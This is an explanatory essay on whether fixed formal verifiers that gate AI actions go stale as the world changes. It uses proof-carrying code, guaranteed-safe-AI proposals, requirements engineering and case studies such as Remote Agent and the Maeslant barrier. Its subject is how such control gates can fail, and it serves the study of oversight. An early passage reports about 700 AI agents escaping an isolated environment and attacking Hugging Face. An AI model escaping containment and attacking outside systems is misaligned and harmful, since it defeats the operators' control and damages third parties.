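# Do fixed formal verifiers for AI actions go stale as the world changes?

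## What is a fixed formal verifier, and what does its approval rest on?

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a computer program, a chip or another engineered system behaves as its designers intended. Engineers use it where a failure would be very damaging and testing cannot cover every case. Several groups of AI researchers also want to use it as a safeguard for AI. In their proposals, an AI system can suggest any action, but a gate lets the action through to the world only if a small trusted program has checked a proof that the action is acceptable, so nobody has to trust the AI or even understand it.

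A proof of this kind is about a mathematical description of the world, though, and somebody has to write that description at a particular time. A gate is a fixed verifier if its checker, its standard of acceptable behaviour and its description of the world all stay the same for as long as people use it. The worry is that the world will change, and how serious that is depends on what the gate checks.

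### Specifications, tests and proofs

The standard of acceptable behaviour, called a specification, must be a mathematical statement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, distinguishes writing a specification from validating it, which means finding out whether it meets the needs of users and society. Verification is a further step, in which engineers check the system they have built against the specification. The agenda credits formal verification with a "100% guarantee given specified assumptions", but most of the difficulty lies in those assumptions.

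Passing tests can't replace a proof of safety, because a test covers one case and safety is a claim about all of them. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) puts this in logical terms. Let $R(a,w)$ mean "input $w$ makes program $a$ do something forbidden". The program is unsafe if some $w$ satisfies $R(a,w)$, and finding one such input is enough to prove it. The program is safe if $\forall w\,\neg R(a,w)$, that is, if no input makes it do something forbidden, and no finite list of passed tests can prove that. The paper gives an example from July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after escaping an isolated environment that, by OpenAI's account, had passed its tests. The agents had chained together previously unknown vulnerabilities.

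A proof is a finite piece of text, even when it covers infinitely many cases. Finding one may be extremely hard, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. Once a proof is found, a program can check it mechanically by confirming that each line follows from earlier ones by an accepted rule. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of the checker for Metamath, a language for writing mathematics in machine-readable form. The checker is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. An untrusted machine can therefore search for the proof, as long as a trusted program checks it. A proof written out for such a checker is called a proof certificate.

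Searching for proofs was the bottleneck for most of the field's history, but it is much less of one now. According to Kang and Kim, in October 2026 OpenAI published more than seven hundred mathematical manuscripts from an internal model, many of them with versions in Lean, a language whose kernel checks every step. For AI safety, the hard part therefore becomes choosing which statement to ask the machine to prove.

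### Proof-carrying code

The gate for AI actions descends from a technique for running untrusted software. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) wanted to let users install small programs inside the kernel, the core of an operating system, where one bad write to memory can do serious damage. The usual defences were to interpret the program, which was slow, or to insert checks that ran every time. Necula and Lee asked the user for a proof instead. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) set out the theory in more detail. The technique involves a host that will run the code and an untrusted producer who supplies it.

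In one of their cases, a kernel keeps a table with an entry for each user's process. Each entry is two consecutive words of memory, a tag followed by data. A process may read both words of its own entry. It may write to the data word only if the tag is not zero, and it may never write to the tag.

The host's designer begins by publishing a safety policy. Part of the policy is a precondition, a promise about the state of the machine at the moment when the kernel starts the user's program. If $a$ is the address of the tag, and each word takes up eight bytes, the promise is roughly this:

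$$\text{readable}(a)\ \wedge\ \text{readable}(a+8)\ \wedge\ \big(\text{tag}\neq 0 \Rightarrow \text{writable}(a+8)\big)$$

The policy also contains the axioms that a proof may use and a procedure for turning any program into a statement to be proved.

The producer now writes a program of seven machine instructions that reads the data word, adds one to it, and writes it back if the tag is not zero. The procedure then builds the statement by working backwards from the last instruction. Each read adds a requirement that the address be readable, each write adds a requirement that it be writable, and a branch adds the requirements of both paths. For these seven instructions, the statement is that, for every address $a$ and every possible content of memory, the precondition implies that $a+8$ is readable, that $a+8-8$ is readable, and that $a+8$ is writable whenever the tag is not zero.

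The producer has to prove that $a+8-8$ equals $a$, which is nearly trivial. The equation always holds in ordinary arithmetic, but sums on a 64-bit machine wrap around, so there it holds only if $a$ is a valid 64-bit value. The full precondition therefore includes that requirement too.

The producer sends the code and its proof together. The host itself derives the statement to be proved from the code it received, then checks the proof against that statement. If someone altered the code on the way, the statement will usually be different and the proof will no longer fit. If the proof still fits, the altered code is also safe. In this case, the check took 1.4 milliseconds with a checker of about five pages of C, and afterwards the program can run any number of times without further checks.

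Necula and Lee tried the method on four packet filters, programs that pick out the network traffic a user wants to see. When their prover did not get stuck, it found a proof in 5 to 10 seconds, and the host checked the proof in 1 to 3 milliseconds. The filters ran about ten times faster than interpreted ones. Colby, Lee and Necula (2000) later built a version for Java programs. A compiler produced the machine code and the proof, while the host kept its own statement generator, rules and checker.

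According to Necula, the people who run the host still have to trust the implementation of the checker and the soundness of the safety policy. The policy, the larger of the two, rests on a simplified description of the DEC Alpha processor that leaves out the pipeline, the cache, timing and interrupts. Necula and Lee left these out because a complete description would have been very complex and hard to trust. The policy also rests on the precondition, since their safety theorem covers only runs that start in a state where the precondition holds. If the kernel passed the program any address other than that of the right table entry, the proof would still be valid, but the program could write where it should not.

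### From code to the actions of an AI

Tegmark and Omohundro apply this arrangement to AI. They propose that powerful hardware should run only software that comes with a proof of compliance, and that dangerous devices should act only after secure hardware has checked such a proof. Without a proof of safety, a DNA synthesis machine would not start and a drone would not take off. AI may write the code and the proof, but people must write the checker, which they expect to be a few hundred lines of code. People also keep control of the specification, with AI helping them to make it complete. The software that runs would generally be ordinary code rather than a neural network, since the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. AI would turn what a network has learned into this code and prove properties of it.

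A verifier can also check only the AI's actions and leave the AI itself unchanged. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) considers an agent that books a flight or approves an invoice. The operator fixes a policy as a logical formula. A compiler translates the formula, together with public data about the action, into polynomial equations. The agent attaches a short cryptographic proof that the equations have a solution, and the receiving system rejects the action if the proof fails. The receiver does not have to inspect the agent or repeat its computation. Gabbay notes that this certificate does not show that the operator chose a wise policy or that the compiler is free of bugs.

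*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave this family of proposals a common definition. Under its Definition 3.1, a guaranteed safe AI system has a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions can affect the world. The specification describes which of those effects are acceptable, and the verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

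The definition places a demand on each part:

- The specification should express the risks that society is prepared to accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier has to deliver something quantitative. A full proof is the strongest form, but an upper bound on the probability of failure also counts, and so does a guarantee that holds in the limit of more computation.
- The world model should cover all future effects of the AI and its environment that matter to the specification. Where feasible it should be an over-approximation, meaning that it allows for everything that can really happen and usually for more.

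An appendix gives the definition in symbols. A policy $\pi$ is the AI's rule for choosing actions. A world model $m$ takes a state and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. It can return a set rather than just one distribution because the modellers may not know the odds. The specification $\psi(\pi,m)$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range.

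The kernel table fits this scheme quite well. Its world model is the simplified processor plus the precondition, and its specification is the rule about reading and writing. With AI, the world model has to contain more. In one of the paper's examples, a gate for DNA synthesis, the model has to relate molecular structure to disease, and nobody has a description of pathology as complete as a processor manual. Another example is an agent that proposes ways to stabilise the climate. Dalrymple and colleagues think engineers can write adequate models by hand where they know or control the environment, as with aircraft controllers. They concede that this may not be possible for systems that deal directly with human users or the world economy, and that a machine would then have to learn or generate the model. They rank these options by how much safety each would give.

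Specifications get harder to write in the same way. A rule about memory addresses is easy to write down, but it is harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world and people disagree about borderline cases. In mid-2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judged that such methods could not yet support strong assurances about how frontier AI systems behave.

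### What "fixed" can mean

A fixed verifier may keep its checker, its specification or its world model unchanged, and the proposals differ on which.

There is good reason to keep the checker and its logic fixed. Kang and Kim require the formal system to be in place before anyone picks the statement to prove, since a person who could choose the axioms afterwards could prove anything. This matters even more when the checker is meant to constrain an AI, because an AI that could edit the rules of proof would not be constrained at all. A fixed checker also loses little with time, because a valid step of logic stays valid.

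*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal system can certify every valid behaviour above a certain complexity threshold. A fixed verifier would therefore reject some safe actions, which makes it less useful from the first day, whether or not the world changes. The paper favours a separate proof for each instance, which still needs a checker that follows particular rules.

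Specifications and world models are more exposed to time, since they refer to people, equipment and circumstances. The proposals treat them quite differently.

| Proposal | Checker | Specification | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necula and Lee | One small program serves many policies | The host's designer sets it, and can set a different one for each service | A simplified processor and a precondition, both set by the host's designer |
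| Tegmark and Omohundro | People write it and AI may not | People can change it under rules laid down beforehand | Formal models of hardware and of an attacker's abilities |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | Simple enough for people to understand | One specification, several, or a probability distribution over them | May come from learning, and may change during use |
| Gabbay | An approved key and approved settings for the proof system | The operator fixes it, and each certificate identifies it | Public data about the action, supplied for each check |

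Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme calls the rules for changing a specification provable meta-contracts. For example, a meta-contract might set a voting procedure that people use to update a contract when conditions change. So even a proposal that is strict about its checker allows a new specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow the world model to change. They want its relevant parts to be open to audit or monitoring at run time, and they suggest that a learned model could keep training while the system operates. If observations contradict the model, a trustworthy backup should take over. They also describe deploying the system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. An objection that assumes a frozen model therefore doesn't apply to their proposal, but it does apply to a gate that somebody builds to their definition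 and then leaves unchanged.

### Approval is relative to the model

Each approval depends on the model in use at the time, whether or not anyone updates that model. The specification $\psi(\pi,m)$ takes a policy $\pi$ and a model $m$ as inputs, but not the actual world. The gate therefore establishes only that the system meets the specification, to the degree that the guarantee states, if the world behaves in one of the ways that $m$ allows.

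Tegmark and Omohundro sometimes write as though proof gave more than that. They argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. If a safety property has no proof, they reason, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find that way. This is a fair inference for a computer with finitely many states, all of which the axioms describe. It is weaker for a laboratory or a power grid, because the theorem guarantees a violation only in some situation that the axioms permit, and that situation may never arise. A more serious problem for safety is that a proof also excludes violations only in situations that the axioms permit, so a violation could still occur in a real situation that they exclude. Kang and Kim make a similar distinction for conclusions that rest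 on data. A mechanical check can settle whether a conclusion follows from the record, but not whether the record correctly represents the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on the world model. They reply, reasonably, that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least lets people inspect those beliefs. They also show how to include doubt about the model in the guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. A policy that provably meets the specification inside the model should then meet it in the real world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Over a thousand steps, this bound is about 99 percent if $\varepsilon$ is one in a hundred thousand, but about 37 percent if $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, even though the proof is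 the same. Somebody has to estimate $\varepsilon$, and they can only use evidence about the world up to the time they make the estimate.

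## How can a proof that stays valid go stale?

An example with a vehicle and its brakes shows how a world model that was accurate at first can later lead to a crash, even when the logic has no errors.

Suppose an AI drives the vehicle and a gate checks every speed it proposes. The gate approves a speed only if the vehicle could stop before the nearest obstacle. The vehicle first covers some distance before the brakes act, and then some more while they slow it down. At speed $v$, with reaction time $\tau$, deceleration $b$ and a gap $d$ to a stationary obstacle, the gate requires

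$$v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2b}\le d.$$

The engineers tested the brakes when they were new, and set $b$ to 5 m/s² and $\tau$ to half a second. At 10 m/s, the vehicle needs 5 m to react and 10 m to brake, or 15 m in all. A sensor reports a gap of 16 m, so the proof succeeds and the gate approves the speed.

Two years later the brakes have worn and slow the vehicle at only 3.5 m/s². The vehicle now needs 19.3 m to stop from the same speed. The gate still uses the old figure, so it still approves 10 m/s for a gap of 16 m. After the reaction time the vehicle has 11 m left, and it hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{10^2-2\times 3.5\times 11}$, or about 4.8 m/s.

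Every line of the proof is still correct after the crash. It proves that any vehicle able to decelerate at 5 m/s² or more will stop in time, but this vehicle can no longer brake that hard.

If the brakes had never produced more than 3.5 m/s² of deceleration, the proof and the crash would have been the same, but the model would have been wrong from the start. A brake test on the day of delivery would have exposed that mistake, but it could not have detected later wear.

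### What the proof takes from the world

The general form of this argument comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a system is for. According to Zave, the argument grew out of Michael Jackson's ideas about software development and matured in a paper the two wrote in 1997.

*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) uses the example of a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants the number of entries never to exceed the number of payments. The computer that controls the turnstile can detect only coins and pushes on the barrier, not entries, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. It controls entries indirectly, which depends on two facts about the turnstile: nobody can enter without pushing the barrier first, and nobody can push a locked barrier.

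Jackson and Zave strictly separate facts like these from wishes like the zoo's. The facts have to hold whatever the computer does, and observation can refute them. If someone manages to push the barrier before the computer has unlocked it, one of the supposed facts is false, and the computer may no longer be able to ensure what the zoo wants.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, wrote the relation in one line, which students at the University of Waterloo learn as the Zave–Jackson validation formula, according to Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*. Let $W$ stand for what the engineers take to be true of the world, $S$ for how the machine behaves, and $R$ for the requirement. (Jackson's own letter for the world is $E$, for environment.) Then

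$$W, S \vdash R.$$

The symbol $\vdash$ means that $R$ follows from $W$ and $S$ without any other knowledge of the world. Jackson calls $S$ the specification, and it covers only what the machine does at the points where it touches the world. Dalrymple and colleagues use "specification" for the standard of acceptable outcomes, which is closer to $R$. For the vehicle, $W$ contains the deceleration, the reaction time and the gap. $S$ is the rule that the vehicle never drives at a speed that breaks the inequality, and $R$ is that it doesn't hit the obstacle.

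Jackson insists that this is an entailment, not an implication. The implication "if $W$ and $S$ are true, so is $R$" would be another claim about the world, and it could be true by coincidence. The entailment adds no such claim, so no event can refute it. A change in the world can only make $W$ false, and then the entailment no longer shows that $R$ holds. $R$ may still hold. For example, the vehicle with worn brakes will stop in time if the gap is 30 m, but the old proof no longer justifies that conclusion.

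Adding new information is not enough to fix this, because in ordinary logic a deduction stays valid however many premises someone adds. If a mechanic reports that the brakes now give 3.5 m/s² and an engineer adds the report to $W$, the old proof still passes the check. The addition makes things worse, because $W$ is now inconsistent and a prover can derive anything from inconsistent premises. To fix the problem, someone has to remove the old premise.

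$W$ is also partly a forecast from the beginning. Jackson points out that a new system usually changes its surroundings, so $W$ must describe the world as it will be once the system is running. He gives traffic patterns and human habits as examples of what is notoriously hard to predict. If the prediction fails, the engineers' statements about the world "prove eventually to be false".

### Fidelity and adequacy

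Twelve years before Jackson's paper, the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith made a related argument at a symposium on accidental nuclear war. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) begins with a false alarm from 5 October 1960. Radar at the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland picked up the rising moon, and the station reported a large Soviet missile attack. The people who assessed the threat didn't believe the report, partly because the system was new and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

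Smith argues that proving the warning program correct would not have prevented the alarm. Programmers first form a model of the situation a program will deal with, then write both the program and its specification in terms of that model. A proof shows that the program and specification agree, which Smith thinks computer scientists should call "relative consistency" instead of correctness. The proof doesn't address the relation between the model and the world, and he says there is no theory of that relation. Simulations don't address it either, because a simulation runs inside a model.

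Smith's argument is sound, but it isn't about change over time. The moon was rising over Greenland before anyone built a radar there, so the model was wrong from the start. The argument applies equally to a model that was once right and has since become wrong, but we can't use it to estimate how often that happens.

Smith also goes too far when he infers that, because every model leaves things out, no reasoning based on one can be guaranteed correct. A model can leave things out and still contain only true statements. The braking model, for example, ignores the weight of the luggage, which does no harm as long as the brakes really give at least 5 m/s² with the luggage on board. But the proof cannot show which omissions are harmless. Smith grants that models work better for warehouse inventories or flight paths than for situations that depend on human intentions.

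In another of Smith's examples, the model of arithmetic is accurate, but the specification doesn't express what its author wanted. Somebody specifies a program that takes a number $C$ and returns two numbers $A$ and $B$ such that $A\times B=C$. They prove that their program meets the specification, try it on 14, and get 1 and 14, when they wanted 2 and 7. They then rule out the number 1, but a program that returns −1 and −14 meets the new specification.

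A gate's approval therefore depends on two conditions that checking the proof cannot settle. The first is fidelity, which means that the gate's records and model accurately describe the world. Worn brakes violate this condition. The second is adequacy, which means that any action meeting the specification is safe in the sense people care about. The factoring program never met this condition. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026), a design for gating AI agents that states such conditions mathematically, similarly treats the accuracy of the model and the wording of the agreement as separate problems. Either condition can also hold on the first day and fail later.

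### Programs that become part of the world

Meir Lehman, who studied how IBM's programmers worked in the late 1960s, thought that for most useful software such a change was bound to come. Lehman (1980), in *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, sorted programs by what makes them acceptable. For an S-program, a formal specification settles the matter, and the programmer has nothing else to worry about. An E-program takes over some human or social activity, and people judge it by its results. Such a program "has become a part of the world it models", so its own use can change the conditions it has to deal with. Lehman adds that an E-program may be "formally correct but useless". (A third type, the P-program, solves a real-world problem that its authors can state only approximately. Lehman later folded it into the other two.)

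A proof checker is about as pure an S-program as there is, because the rules of logic define its whole job, but the gate around it is an E-program. Lehman and Ramil (2001), in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, describe large systems as buildings made of S-type bricks, and observe that the bricks acquire E-type characteristics once the system is in operation. Even a compiler, which engineers can specify formally, has to change when the programming language does. Similarly, the braking inequality stays correct as mechanics but may well need revision as a rule for a particular vehicle on a particular road.

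Lehman and Ramil's *An Approach to a Theory of Software Evolution* explains that a specification leaves out whatever its writers consider irrelevant, and that something left out can begin to matter when the world changes. The braking model, for instance, leaves out slope, which makes no difference in a flat city. If the owner moves the vehicle to a hilly city, gravity takes about 1 m/s² off the deceleration on a road that falls one metre in every ten. Even with new brakes, the vehicle then needs over 17 m to stop from 10 m/s, so the approval for 16 m is wrong.

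Lehman and Ramil make a broader claim in a later paper, *Software Evolution* (2003). The real world has an unbounded number of properties, and a program accounts for only finitely many, so they conclude that every E-type program contains an unbounded number of assumptions. Some of these will become false, so nobody can guarantee that the program will remain satisfactory. They call this the principle of software uncertainty.

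The principle is less damaging to safety proofs than it sounds, because the number of assumptions matters less than whether the requirement depends on one that has become false. A proof that a vehicle stops in time may depend on half a dozen physical premises, but because the proof is formal, they are written down for people to review. Most software has no such list. Reviewers can still miss an assumption, though, as in the slope example, where they could read every premise without seeing the word "slope".

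Lehman's evidence also concerns more than safety. Under his first law, an E-type system becomes progressively less satisfactory unless people continually adapt it, but users can grow dissatisfied simply because they want new features, even though the old program may still be safe. Godfrey and German, in *On the Evolution of Lehman's Laws*, report that critics have found the empirical basis of the laws thin. However, the more recent doubts they describe are about whether software grows at a steady rate, not whether it needs to change.

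Lehman and Ramil distinguish assumptions that were never valid from assumptions that became invalid. They think the second kind is more likely to cause failures, but they give no count of cases to support this.

### What ages, and how fast

The approval of 10 m/s for a 16 m gap left one metre to spare. Different kinds of change can use up that metre, and some happen much faster than others.

| What ages | Change that makes the approval wrong | Usual timescale |
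|---|---|---|
| A recorded fact, such as the gap | The reading is more than 0.1 seconds old | Seconds or less |
| The model of how things behave, such as the brakes | Deceleration falls below about 4.55 m/s² | Months or years |
| The specification of what counts as safe | A new law demands more than 1 m of clearance | Years |

The gap reading goes out of date so quickly because the vehicle itself travels a metre every tenth of a second. (This assumes that the half-second reaction time starts when the gate gives its approval, not when the sensor takes the reading.) Other facts, such as the height of a bridge, stay accurate for longer.

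The timescale for the model is also only a typical one. Brake pads wear over months, but a mechanic who fits the wrong pads can lower the deceleration in an afternoon. A drop of about 9 percent is enough to make this approval wrong.

A specification can go stale while the model and the facts remain accurate. In the last row of the table, the vehicle stops exactly where the gate's model predicts but still breaks the law. Godfrey and German give an everyday example, where a change in tax law means a shop's till has to calculate tax differently, even though it works as well as it did the day before.

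The meaning of a term can also shift. Jackson notes that "sale" and "payment" can mean different things to the same speaker at different times. In the formulas for the zoo's turnstile, one symbol stands for the insertion of a valid coin. If the government withdraws that coin from circulation, the formulas stay the same, but the zoo is now admitting people who pay with worthless coins.

A logically valid proof stays valid as the world changes. If somebody discovers a bug in a checker after years of use, the checker was wrong from the start, and some of the proofs it accepted may never have been valid. Short cryptographic proofs, such as the ones Gabbay proposes, are a partial exception. They usually rest on the assumption that a forger would need an impossible amount of computation, and a better algorithm or a new kind of computer can make that assumption false.

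### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

The worn brakes led to a wrong approval, but an improvement to the vehicle can also make the gate wrong. Suppose the owner fits better brakes, which give 6.5 m/s². The vehicle now stops from 10 m/s in 12.7 m, but the gate still uses 15 m as the stopping distance, so it wrongly refuses that speed for a gap of 14 m.

A wrong refusal usually wastes only time or money. It can be dangerous when doing nothing is dangerous, for example if the vehicle has stopped on a railway crossing and the verifier blocks it from moving off. Even so, the main worry about stale verifiers is wrong approvals, since verifiers are there to prevent them.

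The central claim of *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* is that every fixed verifier misses some compliant behaviour above a certain level of complexity, but the paper proves a weaker result.

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity close to a million, because no program can do much better than to contain the whole list. The paper encodes a single interaction with an AI (the input, the output and the policy) as a string $x$, and writes $P(x)$ for the claim that the output complies with the policy. It then takes any formal system that is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements, and whose proofs a program can list. The theorem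 is that once $n$ is large enough, such a system cannot prove any statement of the form

$$P(x)\wedge K(x)>n.$$

To prove this, suppose the system could prove such statements for arbitrarily large $n$. Then someone could write a program that goes through all the system's proofs in order, stops at the first one that ends in a statement of this form, and prints the $x$ it mentions. The program needs to contain only a description of the system and the number $n$, which takes about $\log n$ bits to write down. So $x$ has a description far shorter than $n$. But the system has proved that $x$ has no such description, and a sound system can't prove a falsehood.

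Gregory Chaitin published this argument in 1974. The proof depends only on the part about $K(x)$, so it would still hold if $P(x)$ were replaced with any other claim about $x$. The theorem therefore shows that a system can't prove that an interaction is both compliant and highly complex, but a gate only has to prove that the interaction is compliant. The paper's corollary, which is its central claim, omits the part about complexity without acknowledgement, so it does not follow from the theorem.

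The corollary is false for many policies. Suppose the vehicle's sensor reports the gap to a million decimal places, most of them random noise. The string is extremely complex, but the gate can check the inequality by multiplying, adding and comparing, so a modest formal system can prove every true case. The same holds for any policy that a computer can settle in each case by a finite calculation.

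The corollary is true for some policies, but for an older reason. If the AI's output is a program, the policy may be that this program must never do anything forbidden on any input. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that, for such a policy, every fixed sound system fails to verify infinitely many safe programs. Only finitely many strings lie below any given level of complexity, so some of these programs lie above it.

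Attaching a separate proof to each output, as the paper proposes, does not help in these cases because the system contains no proof to attach.

In every version of the result, the verifier can fail only by refusing an acceptable interaction, because a sound system never certifies one that breaks the policy. The theorem also keeps the input, policy and formal system fixed, so it doesn't cover whether a gate will approve the wrong speed when brakes wear out.

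## Have verified systems failed because the specification was wrong from the start?

A verified system can fail because the world changes, as when brakes wear out or a government withdraws a coin, but it can also fail on its first day. To judge how much harm change does, we have to set those early failures aside. They can happen because nobody has proved anything about the part that fails, because the program violates its specification, or because the specification or model was wrong from the start. It can take some investigation to find out which failures had that last cause.

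### An AI controller that stopped in space

In May 1999 NASA handed control of Deep Space 1, a probe for testing new technology, to an AI program called Remote Agent. Operators sent Remote Agent goals instead of a timed list of commands. A planner turned the goals into a plan, an executive carried out the plan by running many tasks at once, and a third component diagnosed faults.

Two years before the flight, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, had examined part of the executive with a model checker. A model checker goes through every state that a finite model can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated property. The team rewrote a program of about 3,000 lines by hand as a model of 500 lines. The model covered the table in which tasks reserve the conditions they depend on, such as a camera being on. The team stated two properties:

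- A task releases all its reservations before it ends.
- If a reserved condition fails, every task that relies on it stops.

Writing the model took about twelve person-weeks, and checking it took about a week. The check found five errors, four of which broke one of the two properties. One error was in a background task that watches for changes by comparing a counter with the value it last saw, and goes to sleep if the two are equal. If a change arrives between the comparison and the sleep, the task still goes to sleep and misses it. Havelund and colleagues suggested making the comparison and the sleep a single uninterruptible step.

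The same mistake, in another part of the executive, stopped Remote Agent in flight. Remote Agent took control late in the morning of 17 May. At about seven the next morning, the ground team realised that Remote Agent had not ordered the ion engine to stop thrusting. One task had missed a signal that arrived after the task made its comparison but before it went to sleep. The task that had sent the signal was waiting for an answer, so neither could continue. More than 300 hours of system-level testing on the ground had never produced this deadlock.

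The failure set the team back a few days and required some overnight work. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) reports that the spacecraft stayed healthy and that the team ended the run with about 70 percent of the experiment's objectives met. They then designed and tested a new six-hour run in about ten hours, and met the remaining objectives on the Friday. They also wrote a patch, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock was unlikely to happen again within six hours.

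Remote Agent's faulty code was not checked against any specification before the flight, because its programmers wrote it after the 1997 check had ended. Havelund and colleagues add that they had set out to evaluate model checking, and had neither the task nor the resources to verify the whole executive. *Model Checking Programs*, a later paper, classes the errors as programming mistakes rather than design errors. After the flight, the NASA group examined the code again without knowing where the fault was. They received it on a Friday, and by Sunday their model checker had found the deadlock. They only needed to check that the program never gets stuck, a property engineers can state without knowing anything about spacecraft.

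The project did make at least one false assumption about the spacecraft. Nayak and colleagues report that the planner's testers had allowed for turns of up to 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour. The assumption was wrong from the start, but it was part of a test plan rather than a proof, and the team found the error before the flight.

### A flood barrier with a partly formal design

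The Maeslant barrier protects Rotterdam from storm surges with two hollow doors that rest in docks beside the shipping channel. When a dangerous surge is coming, the docks fill with water and the doors float out into the channel, where they fill with water and sink to the bottom. A program called BOS decides when to do this. The designers estimated that people get a task this complex wrong about once in a thousand times, so they gave it to a computer. They wanted BOS to fail to close the barrier less than once in 10,000 times.

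The developers used formal methods but did not completely prove any line of the program correct. *Lessons from the Application of Formal Methods* (Chaudron, Tretmans and Wijbrans, 1999) describes 20,000 lines of formal specification and 450,000 lines of C++. Most of the specification served as an exact description for programmers and testers to work from. The team used a model checker to search for deadlocks in models of how the processes communicate, and it exposed significant errors in early designs. For the rest, their tool could check only syntax and types, and people had to look by hand for cases the specification had missed.

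Some years later, Madlener and colleagues returned to one component, which determines whether the water will rise too high. They translated its code into the language of a theorem prover and compared it with the original specification. *A Complete Formal Specification and Verification of the BESW software control system* (Beers, Booy and colleagues, 2025) reports that this comparison revealed some discrepancies. A discrepancy shows that the program and its specification differ, but not which of them describes what the barrier should do.

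The developers never formalised the rules for when and how to operate the barrier. Goorden, van de Mortel-Fronczak and colleagues, in *Lessons learned in the application of formal methods*, tried to do so decades later, for a method that generates a controller from a list of requirements. Their documents listed steps in order, usually without the reasons. One step was to tell the harbour control centre about the closure, and the next was to let water into the docks, so the team wrote a requirement that the docks may fill only after the harbour has confirmed the message. When they showed it to experts on the barrier, they learned that BOS should go ahead without a reply and raise a warning if none comes in time.

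The team's first version of the formula was wrong, and proving that a controller met it would not have exposed the error. Such a controller would have left the docks dry for as long as the harbour failed to answer, possibly during a storm. The team corrected the formula because someone who knew the reason for the step read it.

Beers and colleagues modelled BesW, the system that carries out orders from BOS by running pumps, valves and dock doors. People already relied on its authoritative description, which contains 15,000 lines of low-level code, but nobody had ever checked it formally. The model showed that when pumps malfunction, BesW can run more pumps at once than the electricity budget allows. Unless somebody cut that budget after the description was written, the description was wrong from the start.

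The team then checked 40 properties drawn from this description, their own understanding and conversations with experts. Thirty-six held immediately, one was fundamentally incorrect, and three needed changes to the model or the requirement. For instance, one property was that the gates open whenever the water in the dock is below −2.4 m. The corrected version applies only if the joint that carries the door is down and the gates are not open yet.

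A machine called the locomobile pushes the Maeslant Barrier's doors out and pulls them back. In *Formal verification on the Maeslant Barrier Locomobile software*, Visscher modelled its software from a document of over 500 pages and checked 17 properties. Beers and colleagues describe what appears to be the same study and report that four properties were false because the functional description contained errors.

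None of these papers connects an error to a failed closure, but the barrier did miss its reliability target. *Achterlandstudie Maeslantkering* (Bijl, 2006), a study for the Dutch government, states that the barrier was allowed to fail to close once in 1,000 times, but that the realistic figure for the coming winter, after a programme of improvements, was one in 100. The difference raised the water levels that dikes between the sea and Rotterdam must withstand by up to 20 cm. These figures cover the whole barrier, including its machinery, so they are not evidence that the software's specification was wrong. The legal limit is now one failure in 100, according to the Dutch government's advisory board on IT projects, Adviescollege ICT-toetsing (2023).

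The first closure in a real storm, on 8 November 2007, went well. A computer ran it while nearly 20 specialists stood by, as the Dutch water magazine H2O reported in *Eerste daadwerkelijke sluiting Maeslantkering goed verlopen* (2007). A few successes like this are very weak evidence that the barrier meets its target of one failure in 10,000 closures. The operators would need about 30,000 closures in a row without a failure to confirm that from experience alone with 95 percent confidence. Goorden and colleagues note that the barrier has one test closure a year and rarely closes for a storm.

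### Bad advice in a collision avoidance system

A proof helped engineers find errors in ACAS X before it entered service. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to succeed an older system. It tells airline pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft comes too close. It takes this advice from an enormous table, which a computer calculated by optimising over a probabilistic model of encounters between aircraft.

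Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, a group that included the computer scientist André Platzer, studied the table in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015). A hybrid system is one that combines separate decisions, such as a new piece of advice, with continuous motion. Let $r(t)$ be the horizontal distance between the two aircraft at time $t$ and $h(t)$ the difference in height. The pilot's manoeuvre is safe if

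$$|r(t)|\le 500\ \text{ft}\ \Rightarrow\ |h(t)|>100\ \text{ft}\quad\text{for all } t\ge 0.$$

For each piece of advice, the group worked out the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows it will satisfy this condition, and used a theorem prover to prove the result. The proof assumes that the other aircraft keeps to a steady course and that the pilot responds with at least a certain acceleration.

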